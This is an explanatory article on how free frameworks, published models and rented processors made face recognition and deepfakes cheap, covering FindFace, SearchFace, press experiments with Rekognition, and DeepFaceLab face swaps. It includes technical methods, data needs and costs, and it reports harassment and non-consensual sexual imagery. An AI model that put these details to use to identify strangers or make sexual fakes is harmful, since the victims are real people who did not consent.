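# Easy misuse of open machine-learning tools: face recognition and deepfakes built from public frameworks and rented compute

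## What free software, published models and rented processors provide

Face recognition software compares a photograph of a face with other photographs and reports whose face it probably is. A deepfake is an image, video or recording, made or altered with machine learning, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Until the mid-2010s, both were mostly the work of laboratories and large companies. One person with an ordinary computer can now do either, because free software for building neural networks, networks that others have already trained, and graphics processors rented by the hour have become easy to get. These tools have many legitimate uses, but people also use them to identify strangers, commit fraud, or make sexual images of someone who never agreed to it, which researchers call non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

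### Frameworks, trained models and hired processors

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights, and may have billions of them. Training is the search for weights that give useful answers. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is, uses calculus to work out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next example.

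A framework is free software that supplies this routine ready-made. The best known are TensorFlow, from Google, and PyTorch, which began largely at Facebook. PyTorch includes layers from which to assemble a network, automatic differentiation (the calculus), optimisers that apply the changes, loaders that feed in the data, and code that sends the heavy arithmetic to a graphics processor, as Paszke, Lerer and colleagues describe in *PyTorch* (2019). They print a simplified training routine, fewer than twenty lines long, for a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces fake images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. By 2019 PyTorch was the most used framework at all the major deep-learning conferences, according to *Machine Learning in Python* (2020). A shared framework makes it much easier for outsiders to run the code that a research group publishes.

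A framework does not supply good weights, and training them from scratch is expensive. *Z-Image* (Alibaba's Z-Image Team, 2025) reports that training an image generator with six billion weights took 314,000 processor-hours, or about $628,000 at $2 an hour. A single processor of that type would need almost 36 years. The sum covers only machine rental, and the team presents it as cheap for a model of this quality. *Lens* (2026) reports 192,000 hours on an older, slower processor, which is about a fifth of the arithmetic that Z-Image needed, judging by the two chips' rated speeds. But Lens learned from 800 million captions written by an OpenAI model, so another company's model had already done part of the work.

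Training a network from random weights takes a lot of computation because the network has to learn everything from the examples, from how light falls on skin to which words go with which objects. A pretrained model is a network that somebody has already trained this way. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small set of new examples, and it takes much less computation because the weights already contain most of what the network needs. *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) estimates that adapting FLUX.1-dev, a popular published image model, to a new domain of pictures takes 14 to 21 hours on one graphics card.

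*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that people can teach a model what one person looks like with as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. The method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on file and leaves the original model unchanged. These figures are for the easy end of the range, since the 15 minutes was advertised by one online tutorial and the makers of some of the most popular adaptations cited around 200 photographs.

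Rented compute means graphics processors that a cloud provider hires out by the hour or minute, so users don't need to own one. *Asuka-FM* (Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues, 2026) quotes an October 2026 price of $0.33 an hour for a consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory. At that rate, a 15-minute job costs about eight cents.

The same group trained an image generator "from scratch" on one such card in 161 hours, for $53. I would read this more as reuse than as a counterexample to the pretraining costs described above. The group trained only the central network. They took the component that compresses images and the one that processes the prompt from models that others had published, and some of their training pictures came from other image generators. The model is also about a thirtieth the size of Alibaba's. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the objects, colours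 and positions specified in the prompt, it scores 0.609, against 0.840 for a larger open model that cost about $380,000 to train.

### Recognising a face and generating one

Recognition tools identify a person and output a name or a score. Generation tools produce a new picture, video or recording of a person doing what the user requests. Both use the same frameworks and processors, but they need different things to work on a particular person.

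A recognition system turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that photographs of the same person lie close together. It then compares the unknown face with a gallery, a collection of named photographs. The target need not appear in the network's training data but must appear in the gallery, or the search will return no match or the wrong person. A large collection of named faces is therefore the hard thing to get for someone who wants to identify strangers. A generator needs pictures only of the person it is to imitate, and that person's identity need not be known.

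### Open-weight and hosted models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machine. A hosted model stays on its operator's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use to unrestricted releases of weights, code and data. People often call open-weight models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers withhold the training data and code.

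The operator of a hosted model can limit misuse by refusing requests, blocking outputs, suspending accounts, or repairing a fault for every user at once. Once someone has a copy of a model on a private computer, the developer can do none of this and cannot recall the copy.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators released in 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 behind its own interface, with filters on explicit prompts and celebrity names. A few months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making such images. But OpenAI had also filtered sexual pictures out of its training data, and Stability AI largely had not, so the form of release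 can't fully explain the difference in misuse.

Operators of hosted models can intervene against misuse, but hosting doesn't guarantee that they will. Around the turn of 2026, users of Grok, the hosted model of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images at a peak rate of 7,751 an hour, according to press reports cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

Developers publish frameworks mostly out of scientific habit. Paszke and colleagues describe researchers moving from proprietary packages to free ones that anybody could extend. A large part of the case for publishing weights is that universities and small firms can then study and adapt models they could never afford to train, as the $53 experiment shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people can tune open-weight models for minority languages, run them without sending sensitive data to anyone, and look for flaws that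 the developer missed. Independent auditing depends on this freedom to look for flaws, since outsiders can examine a hosted model only as far as its operator allows. Teachers can take a working model apart in front of a class. Artists and animators use image generators to make pictures, and people who are losing their speech to illness can have a synthetic copy of their own voice. Even Kamachee and colleagues, who strongly criticize developers that release models carelessly, do not conclude that open-weight models do more harm than good. For any single release, the question is its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

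### The barrier to misuse

People made convincing fakes with photo editors before these tools existed, but it took practice and patience. The new tools made it easier. It helps to consider the skill, time, money, data about the target, and access to tools required separately, because these requirements have not all fallen at the same rate or for the same reasons.

**Skill** is what a person has to know. Frameworks removed the need to know calculus, and sites that store models removed the need to know much of the rest. A case from 2022 shows that skill and access are separate. The researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a text model on posts from a notoriously hateful forum and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest of these sites. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) recounts that the company's chief executive first offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings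 and disabled the trial page and one-click set-up. That would have kept out people who could not run the model themselves. The staff then decided to block it completely, which made it harder for everyone to get.

**Time** includes the hours spent learning a tool as well as using it, and it limits how much one person can do. An hour with a photo editor might yield one picture, whereas a model adapted to a person's face will keep producing pictures of them for as long as somebody runs it.

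Money is now the smallest obstacle to misuse. Many tools are free or cheap, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual fakes on the forum 4chan, notes that image and video models are still getting cheaper to use.

The need for **data about the target** used to protect people outside public life, who had far fewer pictures online than film stars did. That protection has mostly gone. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method from 2022, worked from three to five pictures. Nudify apps and websites, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, need only one. The targets that Hawkins and colleagues found included a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

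**Access to the tool** means whether a person can get it at all. Access control is any measure that limits this, including licence terms, identity checks, takedowns and bans.

A person who lacks one of these can often make up for it with another. Nudify services sell credits, so their customers can use money instead of skill. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes communities in which some members request images and others make them, so the requester needs neither skill nor access. A measure that makes one of these harder to get may therefore just lead people to rely on another. How many people give up depends on who they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removing a model from a site significantly hinders many casual users, but motivated users can still find saved copies.

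### From developer to victim

Kamachee and colleagues describe the route from a published model to an abusive video as a supply chain. The table follows their stages and adds the points of control from *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which sorts the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into eleven categories.

| Stage | What happens there | Where someone could limit access |
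|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains a model, then publishes the weights or keeps the model hosted | Choice of training data, safeguards, licence, the decision to release |
| Model host | Stores models for others to download (Hugging Face, Civitai, and GitHub for code) | Upload rules, approval before download, takedowns, bans |
| Modifier | Fine-tunes a model for a new purpose and often uploads the result | The model host again, and the cloud provider that rents out processors |
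| App | Puts a simple page or button in front of a model | App stores, search engines, advertising platforms, web hosting, sign-in services, payment companies |
| Victim | Suffers the harm, often after the image spreads through social media, messages or dedicated sites | The platforms that carry the image, and the law |

Most of the models in circulation are derived from a few originals and distributed through a few sites, which is why Kamachee and colleagues call developers and model hosts the bottlenecks. Later stages of the chain involve many more people. Some stages repeat, since one modifier uploads a model and the next downloads it and changes it again. Someone with enough skill can also download a model and use it without an app. In the Grok case, one company's products covered several stages, because the chatbot made the images and posted them as replies on X, the social network that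 Musk also controls.

Pressure on one stage does not easily affect the others. Ding and colleagues know of no study that traces nudify apps to the models they use, and the apps do not disclose those models. A regulator who shuts down an app may therefore not learn which developer or host supplied its model.

Face recognition follows a similar path, in which somebody takes a published network from a code host and builds a search tool with it. Unlike a deepfake, the tool also needs a large collection of named photographs to search. Whoever holds such a collection, for example a social network or a licensing agency, can therefore influence whether the tool works.

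## 2014 to 2019: face recognition becomes something one person can build

In 2014 the most accurate face recognition systems belonged to companies and laboratories with large private collections of photographs. Facebook trained its DeepFace network on 4.4 million pictures of about 4,000 people, and Google was soon using more than 500 million pictures of over 10 million people, according to *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015). By 2019 anyone could download a network that came close to Google's 2015 score on the standard test, or pay Amazon a few dollars to recognise faces, so the software was now easier to get than the gallery of named photographs.

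### From a photograph to a name

The software first detects faces by scanning a picture and drawing a box around anything that looks like one. When Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues collected a million faces from the photo site Flickr, they found that up to a fifth of the detections could be false.

The next step is alignment. OpenFace, a free package from Carnegie Mellon University, resizes every face to the same dimensions and shifts the picture so that the eyes and nose always fall in the same place. This reduces the variation in the network's input. Google's FaceNet system (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, *FaceNet*, 2015) used only a tight crop, probably because it had enough examples to learn from tilted heads directly.

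A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, which in FaceNet is a list of 128 numbers. These numbers don't correspond neatly to features a person would name, such as nose width. Turovsky (2016) reports in *The end of privacy* that engineers at N-Tech.Lab, a small Moscow company, did not know what many of the roughly 80 numbers in their own embeddings meant.

To compare two faces, the software subtracts one embedding from the other, number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. FaceNet scales every embedding to a length of 1, so this squared distance runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. To search a gallery, the software repeats the calculation for every photograph and sorts the results.

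Last comes the threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. Schroff and colleagues give an example with two people photographed in different lighting and poses, in which a threshold of 1.1 sorts every pair correctly. With millions of people no threshold does that, because some strangers look more alike than two bad photographs of one person. The false match rate, which Schroff and colleagues call the false accept rate, measures one side of the problem. At a threshold d it is

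false match rate = (pairs of different people with distance ≤ d) ÷ (all pairs of different people)

A stricter threshold lowers this rate, but the system then misses more true matches. Some systems apply no threshold. POGO's *About-Face* describes one that Amazon developed with an Oregon police department, which returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. The list always contains somebody, even when the person in the photograph is not in the gallery.

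### How the network learns to separate faces

Schroff and colleagues trained FaceNet on triplets of photographs. Two show the same person (the "anchor" and the "positive") and the third shows somebody else (the "negative"). If f is the network, they wanted every triplet to satisfy

‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + α < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance and α is a margin. In words, the stranger must be farther away than the second photograph of the same person, and farther by at least α. The triplet loss adds up how far the triplets fall short of this:

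L = Σ max(0, ‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² − ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖² + α)

Suppose the margin is 0.2, two photographs of one person are 0.5 apart, and a photograph of a stranger is 0.6 from the first of them. The loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, so training changes the weights to pull the matching pair together and push the stranger away. If the stranger were 0.9 away, the sum would be negative, so the loss would be zero and that triplet would not change the weights.

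Most random triplets are useless in this way, so the choice of triplets matters a great deal. But when Schroff and colleagues always picked the most confusing strangers, training could collapse early, with the network giving every face the same embedding. They chose instead strangers whose embeddings were farther away than the matching photograph's but still inside the margin.

The number of possible triplets also grows much faster than the collection. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) avoided triplets by training a network to sort photographs by person, as an ordinary classifier does. Each person in the training data has a "centre", a direction that training adjusts along with the network's other weights. All embeddings have the same length and therefore lie on a sphere, so the angle θ between a photograph's embedding and a centre measures how well they match.

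An ordinary classifier has little left to correct once a photograph is clearly closer to the right centre than to any other. ArcFace makes the task harder on purpose by adding a fixed margin m to the angle with the right centre. For one photograph the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s·cos(θ + m)) ÷ ( exp(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ exp(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the wrong centres and s is a scaling constant. Take a photograph 40 degrees from its own centre and 55 degrees from the nearest wrong one. An ordinary classifier already has it right. With a margin of 20 degrees, the loss treats the photograph as 60 degrees from its own centre, so training keeps pulling it in. This produces tight clusters with wide gaps between them.

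After training, Deng and colleagues discard the centres and keep only the part of the network that computes embeddings. That part also works on people who were not in the training data.

### What the public packages added

FaceNet's method was public from March 2015, but its weights and its 100 to 200 million training photographs remained private. In October, Carnegie Mellon University released *OpenFace* (2015), a free system that imitated FaceNet. Its developers wrote in the documentation that large private datasets drove the leading research and that they knew of no open model trained on such datasets. The largest public training set then held about 500,000 photographs of some 10,000 celebrities.

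The first version of OpenFace was poor. OpenFace (2016) reports that a January update raised accuracy from 76.1% to 92.9% and cut training time from a week to a day. FaceNet had scored 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the standard test of the time, in which a system decides whether two news photographs show the same person. With an error rate of 7%, against FaceNet's 0.4%, the updated OpenFace was good enough for a demonstration but not a usable tool.

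The gap had almost closed by February 2017. dlib's *High Quality Face Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2017), by the programmer Davis King, announced a pretrained face recognition model for dlib, a free software library. The model scored 99.38% on LFW, and King placed it in the public domain. According to O'Reilly's *Face recognition with dlib*, it was trained on three million faces and fits in a 21.4-megabyte file. Users no longer needed a dataset, a graphics processor for training, or an understanding of triplets.

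ArcFace then made the private collections less important for training. Deng and colleagues trained it on the public set of half a million photographs and reached 99.53% on LFW, 0.1 percentage points below FaceNet, which had used at least 200 times as many photographs. The method takes "several lines of code" in a standard framework, and they trained on four graphics processors. They also released their code, their trained models and a cleaned-up set of 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, derived from a Microsoft collection that the company later withdrew. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) still treats ArcFace, by then five years old, as state of the art.

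People could still use a free model incorrectly. Under King's announcement, one reader complained that photographs of different people came out more than 90% similar. The reader had measured the angle between the embeddings, and King replied that this model needed straight-line distance. The program had produced the misleading scores without an error message.

The test scores were also easy to misread. LFW contains about 13,000 photographs of 5,000 people. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues mixed one photograph of each target with up to a million photographs of strangers, and each system had to rank the target's photograph first. Systems that had scored above 95% on LFW succeeded only 35% to 75% of the time.

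### The gallery becomes the scarce ingredient

A face recognition model can be trained on any large collection of faces, and celebrities' faces work well, but the gallery it searches must include the people the user is looking for. Social networks and government agencies had large collections of named faces but did not usually share them. According to AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters*, Google's chief executive said in 2011 that the company could release a tool for identifying people from a snapshot but would not, because of the consequences.

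The Russian app FindFace appeared in February 2016 because VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, let outside developers extract its users' photographs. N-Tech.Lab, which supplied the recognition software, had four servers and fewer than ten employees. In the test with a million strangers, its network had already done better than Google's on photographs of celebrities, although it was trained on 18 million pictures and Google's on 500 million. Turovsky recounts that Maxim Perlin, an advertising man, then proposed an app for searching VKontakte because its photographs were available. Facebook and Instagram prohibited such extraction, and Perlin said FindFace did not cover them for that reason.

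By May 2016 the service had about 500,000 users and had run almost three million searches against nearly a billion photographs, according to Biometric Update. Turovsky puts the collection at only three million photographs, but the larger figure is more plausible because Perlin claimed that FindFace could identify about 70% of VKontakte's users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Perlin had a reason to exaggerate, but an art student named Egor Tsvetkov got a similar result. Biometric Update's *Russian photographer uses facial recognition in social media experiment* reports that Tsvetkov photographed strangers on the St Petersburg metro and found 60% to 70% of those aged 18 to 35.

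Tsvetkov meant the project as a warning. On April 9, 2016, three days after the press covered it, users of the anonymous forum Dvach began using FindFace to identify women who had appeared in pornography or advertised on a prostitution website. Global Voices' *Facial Recognition Service Becomes a Weapon Against Russian Porn Actresses* (2016) reports that they saved copies of the women's VKontakte pages, so that deleting an account would not help, and sent messages to the women's families and friends. Turovsky adds that forum users posted pictures of the women with their children and parents. VKontakte banned the group the harassers had set up on its site. Perlin said there was no way to stop people from using the service like this, and offered to help find those responsible.

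This may be the first documented harassment campaign run through a public face search tool, though no report from the time describes it that way. The AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 315*, under the same date. Nobody seems to have counted the women affected.

FindFace charged $2.50 a month for up to 75 searches and $7 a month to hide one's own profile from other people's searches. It also had defenders. Residents of a St Petersburg apartment block used it to identify two arsonists from lift camera footage. One man used it to warn women whom strangers had secretly filmed in public toilets. He did so after a stranger used the app to find a relative of his in one of the videos.

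N-Tech.Lab closed public access in the autumn of 2018 to concentrate on business and government customers. Within months there was a free replacement, SearchFace, which Meduza's *Creeped out by Facebook’s algorithms?* (2019) reported on in February 2019. A three-person team had built the site on half a billion VKontakte photographs, using its own recognition software, so it did not need N-Tech.Lab's. The team had collected the photographs in the summer of 2018, before VKontakte let users lock an entire profile, and a team starting a year later would have found fewer photographs of faces to collect.

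VKontakte threatened to sue, and two days after the site was discovered, the developers removed the links to people's profiles. The rest of the site kept working. Meduza's reporter had found pictures of himself that he had never seen, taken at a friend's wedding and posted on an account that had since been locked. Locking an account did not remove its pictures from a search that already included them. This problem mattered much more once the American company Clearview AI gathered billions of pictures from across the web. According to AlgorithmWatch, Dvach users repeated their campaign against women in the sex industry with SearchFace's successor.

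### Bryant Park for $60

Scraping a social network takes some programming and a willingness to break its rules. Two experiments by the press showed that a person could do a lot without either if there were few enough targets.

Sahil Chinoy, a graphics editor at the New York Times, published the better known of the two in April 2019 under the title *We built an ‘unbelievable’ (but legal) facial recognition machine*. The system had three cheap or free components. The footage came from cameras in Bryant Park, in Manhattan, which stream to the public so that people can check whether the lawn is open or the ice rink is busy. The gallery consisted of public photographs of people who worked near the park, mostly from their employers' websites. Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service open to anyone with an account, matched the faces.

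The team ran one day of footage through it. Rekognition detected 2,750 faces in nine hours, counting the same person again each time they appeared in another frame, and returned several possible identifications. One matched a frame to the website portrait of a professor at a nearby college of optometry, with a similarity score of 89%. The professor confirmed the match to the team and was astonished, since the camera had caught only the side of his head. He had been on his way to lunch with a job candidate, a meeting an employer might want to keep private. The experiment cost about $60, or roughly two cents per detected face.

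Forbes had run a smaller test in 2018. Its reporter worked with an independent researcher, Matt Svensson, to load staff portraits and stock photographs into Rekognition and send a text message whenever the system found a match. icon.ink quotes Svensson's estimate that this cost under $10, including trial runs. The reporter then submitted a short selfie video and got a 99% match. The target cooperated and looked into the camera, which made the task much easier, so the Bryant Park test is better evidence about finding people who do not know they are being watched.

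In both experiments, the journalists used Rekognition, Amazon's hosted model, instead of building their own recognition system. Amazon supplied the detector, the network and the computers, and the journalists uploaded pictures and received scores. They could not inspect the network or learn what error rates its scores corresponded to. Like any operator of a hosted model, Amazon could in principle have intervened. It recommended a threshold of at least 99% for identifying people, but Chinoy notes that critics complained it had no way to enforce this.

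With dlib or ArcFace, the user has to connect the steps and choose a threshold, which might take a beginner several days. After that, the work costs almost nothing, and no company sees the searches or can stop them. The larger of Deng and colleagues' two networks takes 15.4 milliseconds to turn a face into an embedding on their hardware, so it could process all 2,750 faces from Bryant Park in about 42 seconds. Both routes need the same gallery, which here took only a few hours to copy from staff pages where employers had already put names to the portraits.

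### What a single hit is worth

Chinoy's article does not give the size of the gallery or the number of wrong matches. If the gallery held 500 portraits, one per person, checking 2,750 detected faces against it would take 2,750 × 500 = 1,375,000 comparisons, nearly all between two different people. The expected number of wrong matches would be about this total multiplied by the false match rate.

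Suppose also that 20 of the detected faces belong to people in the gallery and that the system finds all 20. The last column gives the share of hits that would then be correct.

| False match rate | Expected wrong matches | Chance that a given stranger matches somebody | Share of hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,375 | 39% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 14 | 0.5% | 59% |
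| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1.4 | 0.05% | 94% |

A false match rate of 1 in 1,000 might be tolerable for unlocking a phone, where the system makes one comparison, but in a search of this size it produces almost 70 wrong hits for every correct one. Even at 1 in 100,000, an amateur who trusts a single hit is wrong about two times in five. The wrong hits would also tend to cluster, because a stranger who resembles someone in the gallery will probably match in frame after frame. Ten hits on the same name within a minute may therefore all come from one such stranger.

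A package's published accuracy gives little protection against this. Dlib's score of 99.38% on LFW means it gets about one pair in 160 wrong. If those errors were equally common among matching and non-matching pairs, the same threshold would produce about 8,500 wrong matches in the Bryant Park example.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran a real search of this kind in 2018. It loaded 25,000 arrest photographs into Amazon's Rekognition and searched them for every member of Congress, using the default settings, for $12.33 (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). With 535 members, that is about 13.4 million comparisons. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members. If each had one wrong match, the false match rate was about 1 in 480,000. That is lower than the rate in the middle row of the table, yet the system still linked 5% of the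 people searched to a stranger's arrest. People of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. A single average rate can hide such differences, though 28 cases are too few to measure them precisely.

A stricter threshold would have removed many of these errors, but it would also have removed correct matches. In the Bryant Park test, no match, right or wrong, reached the 99% that Amazon recommended, so the system would not have identified the professor at that threshold.

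A score of 89% measures resemblance on Amazon's own scale, not the chance that the match is correct. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, warns that scores from different algorithms are not comparable. It also found, with galleries of 1.6 and 12 million people, that strangers tend to get higher scores in larger galleries, which contain more people who look alike. Bellingcat's *Using the New Russian Facial Recognition Site SearchFace* (2019) shows the effect from a user's side. True matches for a Russian soldier scored between 0.80 and 0.85, while a search for an American basketball player with no known VKontakte presence still returned two lookalikes at about 0.70. Without the first search for comparison, a user might not be suspicious of a score of 0.70.

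Better algorithms have since reduced these errors, but they still depend on good pictures. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes later government tests in which 45 of 105 algorithms found more than 99% of the people they should have in a gallery of 1.6 million police portraits, while returning a wrong match in 0.3% of searches. Only three algorithms met the same standard when the gallery held three million portraits and the two photographs were taken at least 12 years apart. An amateur using a park camera has worse pictures than these police portraits.

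Careful investigators therefore treat a hit as a lead. Aric Toler of Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, told AlgorithmWatch that he compares moles, scars and the shape of the ear lobes, then looks for evidence unrelated to the face, such as a phone number. A second face recognition program is a weaker check, since two faces that one network scores as similar may well get a similar score from another. In March 2022 an experienced Dutch journalist used a face search site and a Microsoft similarity score to identify a woman in a Russian embassy video about the war in Ukraine, and named the wrong person. The journalist posted a correction, but the wrongly named woman's picture stayed in the thread, with a link to a summer camp she had once attended.

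## 2017 to 2022: face-swapped video made with free software and rented processors

In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which a celebrity's face replaced the performer's. The username soon became the general word for such fakes. Free programs made the method widely available within weeks, but for the next five years a good face swap still took thousands of pictures, days of processor time and a lot of practice. Anyone without the patience could pay someone else to make the video. People who didn't own a graphics processor could also rent one, which gave the rental companies a chance to intervene.

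### From one Reddit account to free programs

The Reddit user who originally posted the videos claimed to be a hobbyist programmer, according to VICE's *I Paid $30 to Create a Deepfake Porn of Myself*, and used a forum where people edited actresses' faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked*, reported on the videos on December 11, 2017. According to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, other Reddit users had built FakeApp by the middle of January, which let people who could not program use the method. Two free projects, FaceSwap and DeepFaceLab, developed the method further. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFaceLab*, describe the original code's results as rather poor and call their own program the dominant one.

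Social platforms reacted within two months. On January 31, The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018) reported that fakes were disappearing from Reddit and from Gfycat, a site for short clips. An update to an NPR story (2018) noted that Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub had since banned them. Discord also banned them. The bans covered the videos and the groups that shared them, but the programs stayed online. GitHub did not disable DeepFaceLab's page until August 2024.

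Some of the banned users moved to a new site, founded in 2018, with a video section and a forum. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected its public pages in late 2023. They cite earlier research which found that, because of the bans, members distrusted mainstream platforms and had no other practical source of help with sexual deepfakes. The site had little activity until about 2021. The bans may have slowed its growth, but Google searches for deepfakes were also much rarer before 2021, so the slow start is weak evidence that the bans worked.

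FaceSwap's team would not help with sexual uses of its program. DeepFaceLab's developer had no such objection, which was partly why forum members preferred it. Han and colleagues report that several of the people behind DeepFaceLab appeared to be active on the forum. Refusing help had little effect when other people were offering it. One maker of parody videos opposed using the technology for pornography but joined the pornographic forum to learn, telling VICE that users of other forums just told people to read the documentation.

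### How the software swaps a face

A face swap needs footage of two people: the source, whose face will appear in the result, and the destination, whose face it replaces. The software first cuts the face out of every frame, using the same detection and alignment steps as face recognition. It can also draw a mask around the face so that hair, glasses or a passing hand do not interfere with the swap.

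The network has two kinds of parts. An encoder compresses a picture of a face into a much smaller set of numbers, called a code, and a decoder draws a face from a code. In the simpler of DeepFaceLab's two designs, both people share one encoder, but each has a decoder of their own. During training the network compresses each picture and then tries to redraw it. If E is the encoder and D is a decoder, training reduces

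loss = Σ d( D_source(E(x)), x ) + Σ d( D_destination(E(y)), y )

where x runs over pictures of the source, y runs over pictures of the destination, and d measures how far the redrawn picture is from the original. This is the reconstruction loss. Petrov and colleagues combine two measures for d. Mean squared error compares the pictures pixel by pixel, which helps clarity. Structural dissimilarity compares the patterns in small patches, and with it the network learns the general look of a face faster.

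Each decoder draws only one person, so its weights can store what never changes, such as the shape of that person's nose. The code has to carry what differs from picture to picture, mainly the expression, the direction of the head and the lighting. Because the same encoder produces the codes for both people, it tends to encode a half-smile the same way for each. A face recognition network does nearly the opposite, because it is trained to keep the identity and ignore the expression.

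The swap itself takes one change. The software encodes a frame of the destination and gives the code to the source's decoder:

swapped face = D_source(E(y))

If the person in the video is half-smiling and looking left, the decoder draws the source with the same expression and pose. The user doesn't need pairs of pictures showing the two people making the same expression, which would be almost impossible to collect.

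No real picture exists of the source making the destination's exact expression in the same light, so the loss never measures the swapped face. Training only makes each decoder good at redrawing its own person, and how well the swap works depends on how interchangeable the two people's codes are. Petrov and colleagues found that the simple design did not carry over enough of the destination's lighting. Their more complex design uses a single shared decoder and separates the two people in a middle section of the network. It copies the lighting better and handles differences in face shape better.

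The last stage puts the new face back into the frame. The software reverses the alignment so that the face sits at its original angle, adjusts the skin colour, blends the edges and sharpens details that the network smoothed away. Petrov and colleagues complain that earlier programs often neglected this stage. Even a good face looks fake at once if its edge is visible.

### Why it took thousands of pictures and days of processing

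A decoder can draw only what it has learned from pictures of the person it was trained on. If those pictures never show the source in profile, the swapped face will blur or distort when the person in the destination video turns sideways. Experienced forum members therefore advised collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of each target, with as many angles and expressions as possible, according to Han and colleagues. They also wanted the lighting and skin tone in the pictures to match the destination video.

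Video makes it easy to collect hundreds of pictures of a face. Fifteen seconds at 30 frames a second gives 450, as VICE points out, but the frames of one short clip are nearly identical, so they add little variety. Actors were easy targets because their interviews and films show them from many angles, and because forum members shared finished collections of their faces, nearly always for free. People who wanted pictures of somebody new usually had to collect them themselves. Only 8% of the 326 threads asking for a new collection received a link to one.

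The processing took a long time because this kind of network is one-to-one. It learns a particular pair of faces, and much of the training has to be repeated for the next pair. Starting from a pretrained model reduces the training needed but doesn't eliminate it. *Practical Digital Disguises* (2022) describes a benign use of DeepFaceLab, in which researchers protected patients' privacy by replacing their faces in medical recordings with those of other characters. The researchers started from a network they had already trained on six people, but still had to train it for the same number of steps again for every session.

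Higher-quality videos cost even more to make. Petrov and colleagues trained the models for their comparison videos in about three hours on one gaming graphics card, but the faces measured only 96 pixels on each side. A face 256 pixels on each side has about seven times as many pixels and needs a larger network to draw well. To demonstrate its cloud service, Oracle trained FaceSwap for 24 hours on 2,400 pictures.

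Petrov and colleagues compare their program to a point-and-shoot camera and report that it can run on a graphics card with two gigabytes of memory. However, a moderator of the forum recommended a card with five or six times as much memory, and about half of the threads in the forum's sections on sexual deepfake videos were requests for help with problems. Both accounts can be true, since getting any output from the program is much easier than producing a convincing video.

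### An amateur's $552 and a customer's $30

In December 2019 the reporter Timothy B. Lee described a first attempt at face-swapping for the technology site Ars Technica. Lee tried to put the face of Data, the android from *Star Trek*, onto Mark Zuckerberg testifying before Congress. The Daily Dot (2019) reports that Lee collected hours of footage and cut it down to nine minutes of Data and seven of Zuckerberg. FaceSwap turned these into thousands of pictures, and Lee deleted the bad ones by hand, leaving 2,598 of Data and 2,224 of Zuckerberg. Lee then rented a machine with four Nvidia T4 processors and ran the training on it nonstop for a week.

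The rental cost $552. If the whole sum went on that week, the machine cost about $3.30 an hour, or 82 cents for each processor. The project took two weeks. The Daily Dot judged the clip "far from convincing". An experienced user would have done better with the same machine, and renting more compute would not have made up for the lack of experience.

In the same year, a VICE reporter paid someone $30 for a face-swapped video. The reporter sent a maker who advertised on a deepfake forum a 13-second clip from a phone's front camera and a link to a pornographic video. The maker replied that evening, sent sample pictures the next morning, and went ahead without being told that the face in the clip was the reporter's own or that anybody had consented.

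At Lee's rate, $30 would have rented the machine for about nine hours, leaving nothing to pay for the maker's work. The maker probably owned a graphics card, trained the network for much less than a week, and accepted little pay for the time. Experience also saved money, as did repeat business. The maker offered the reporter a discount on further videos because the network was already trained on the face. The reporter had to supply less than 15 seconds of video and needed no software, hardware or technical knowledge.

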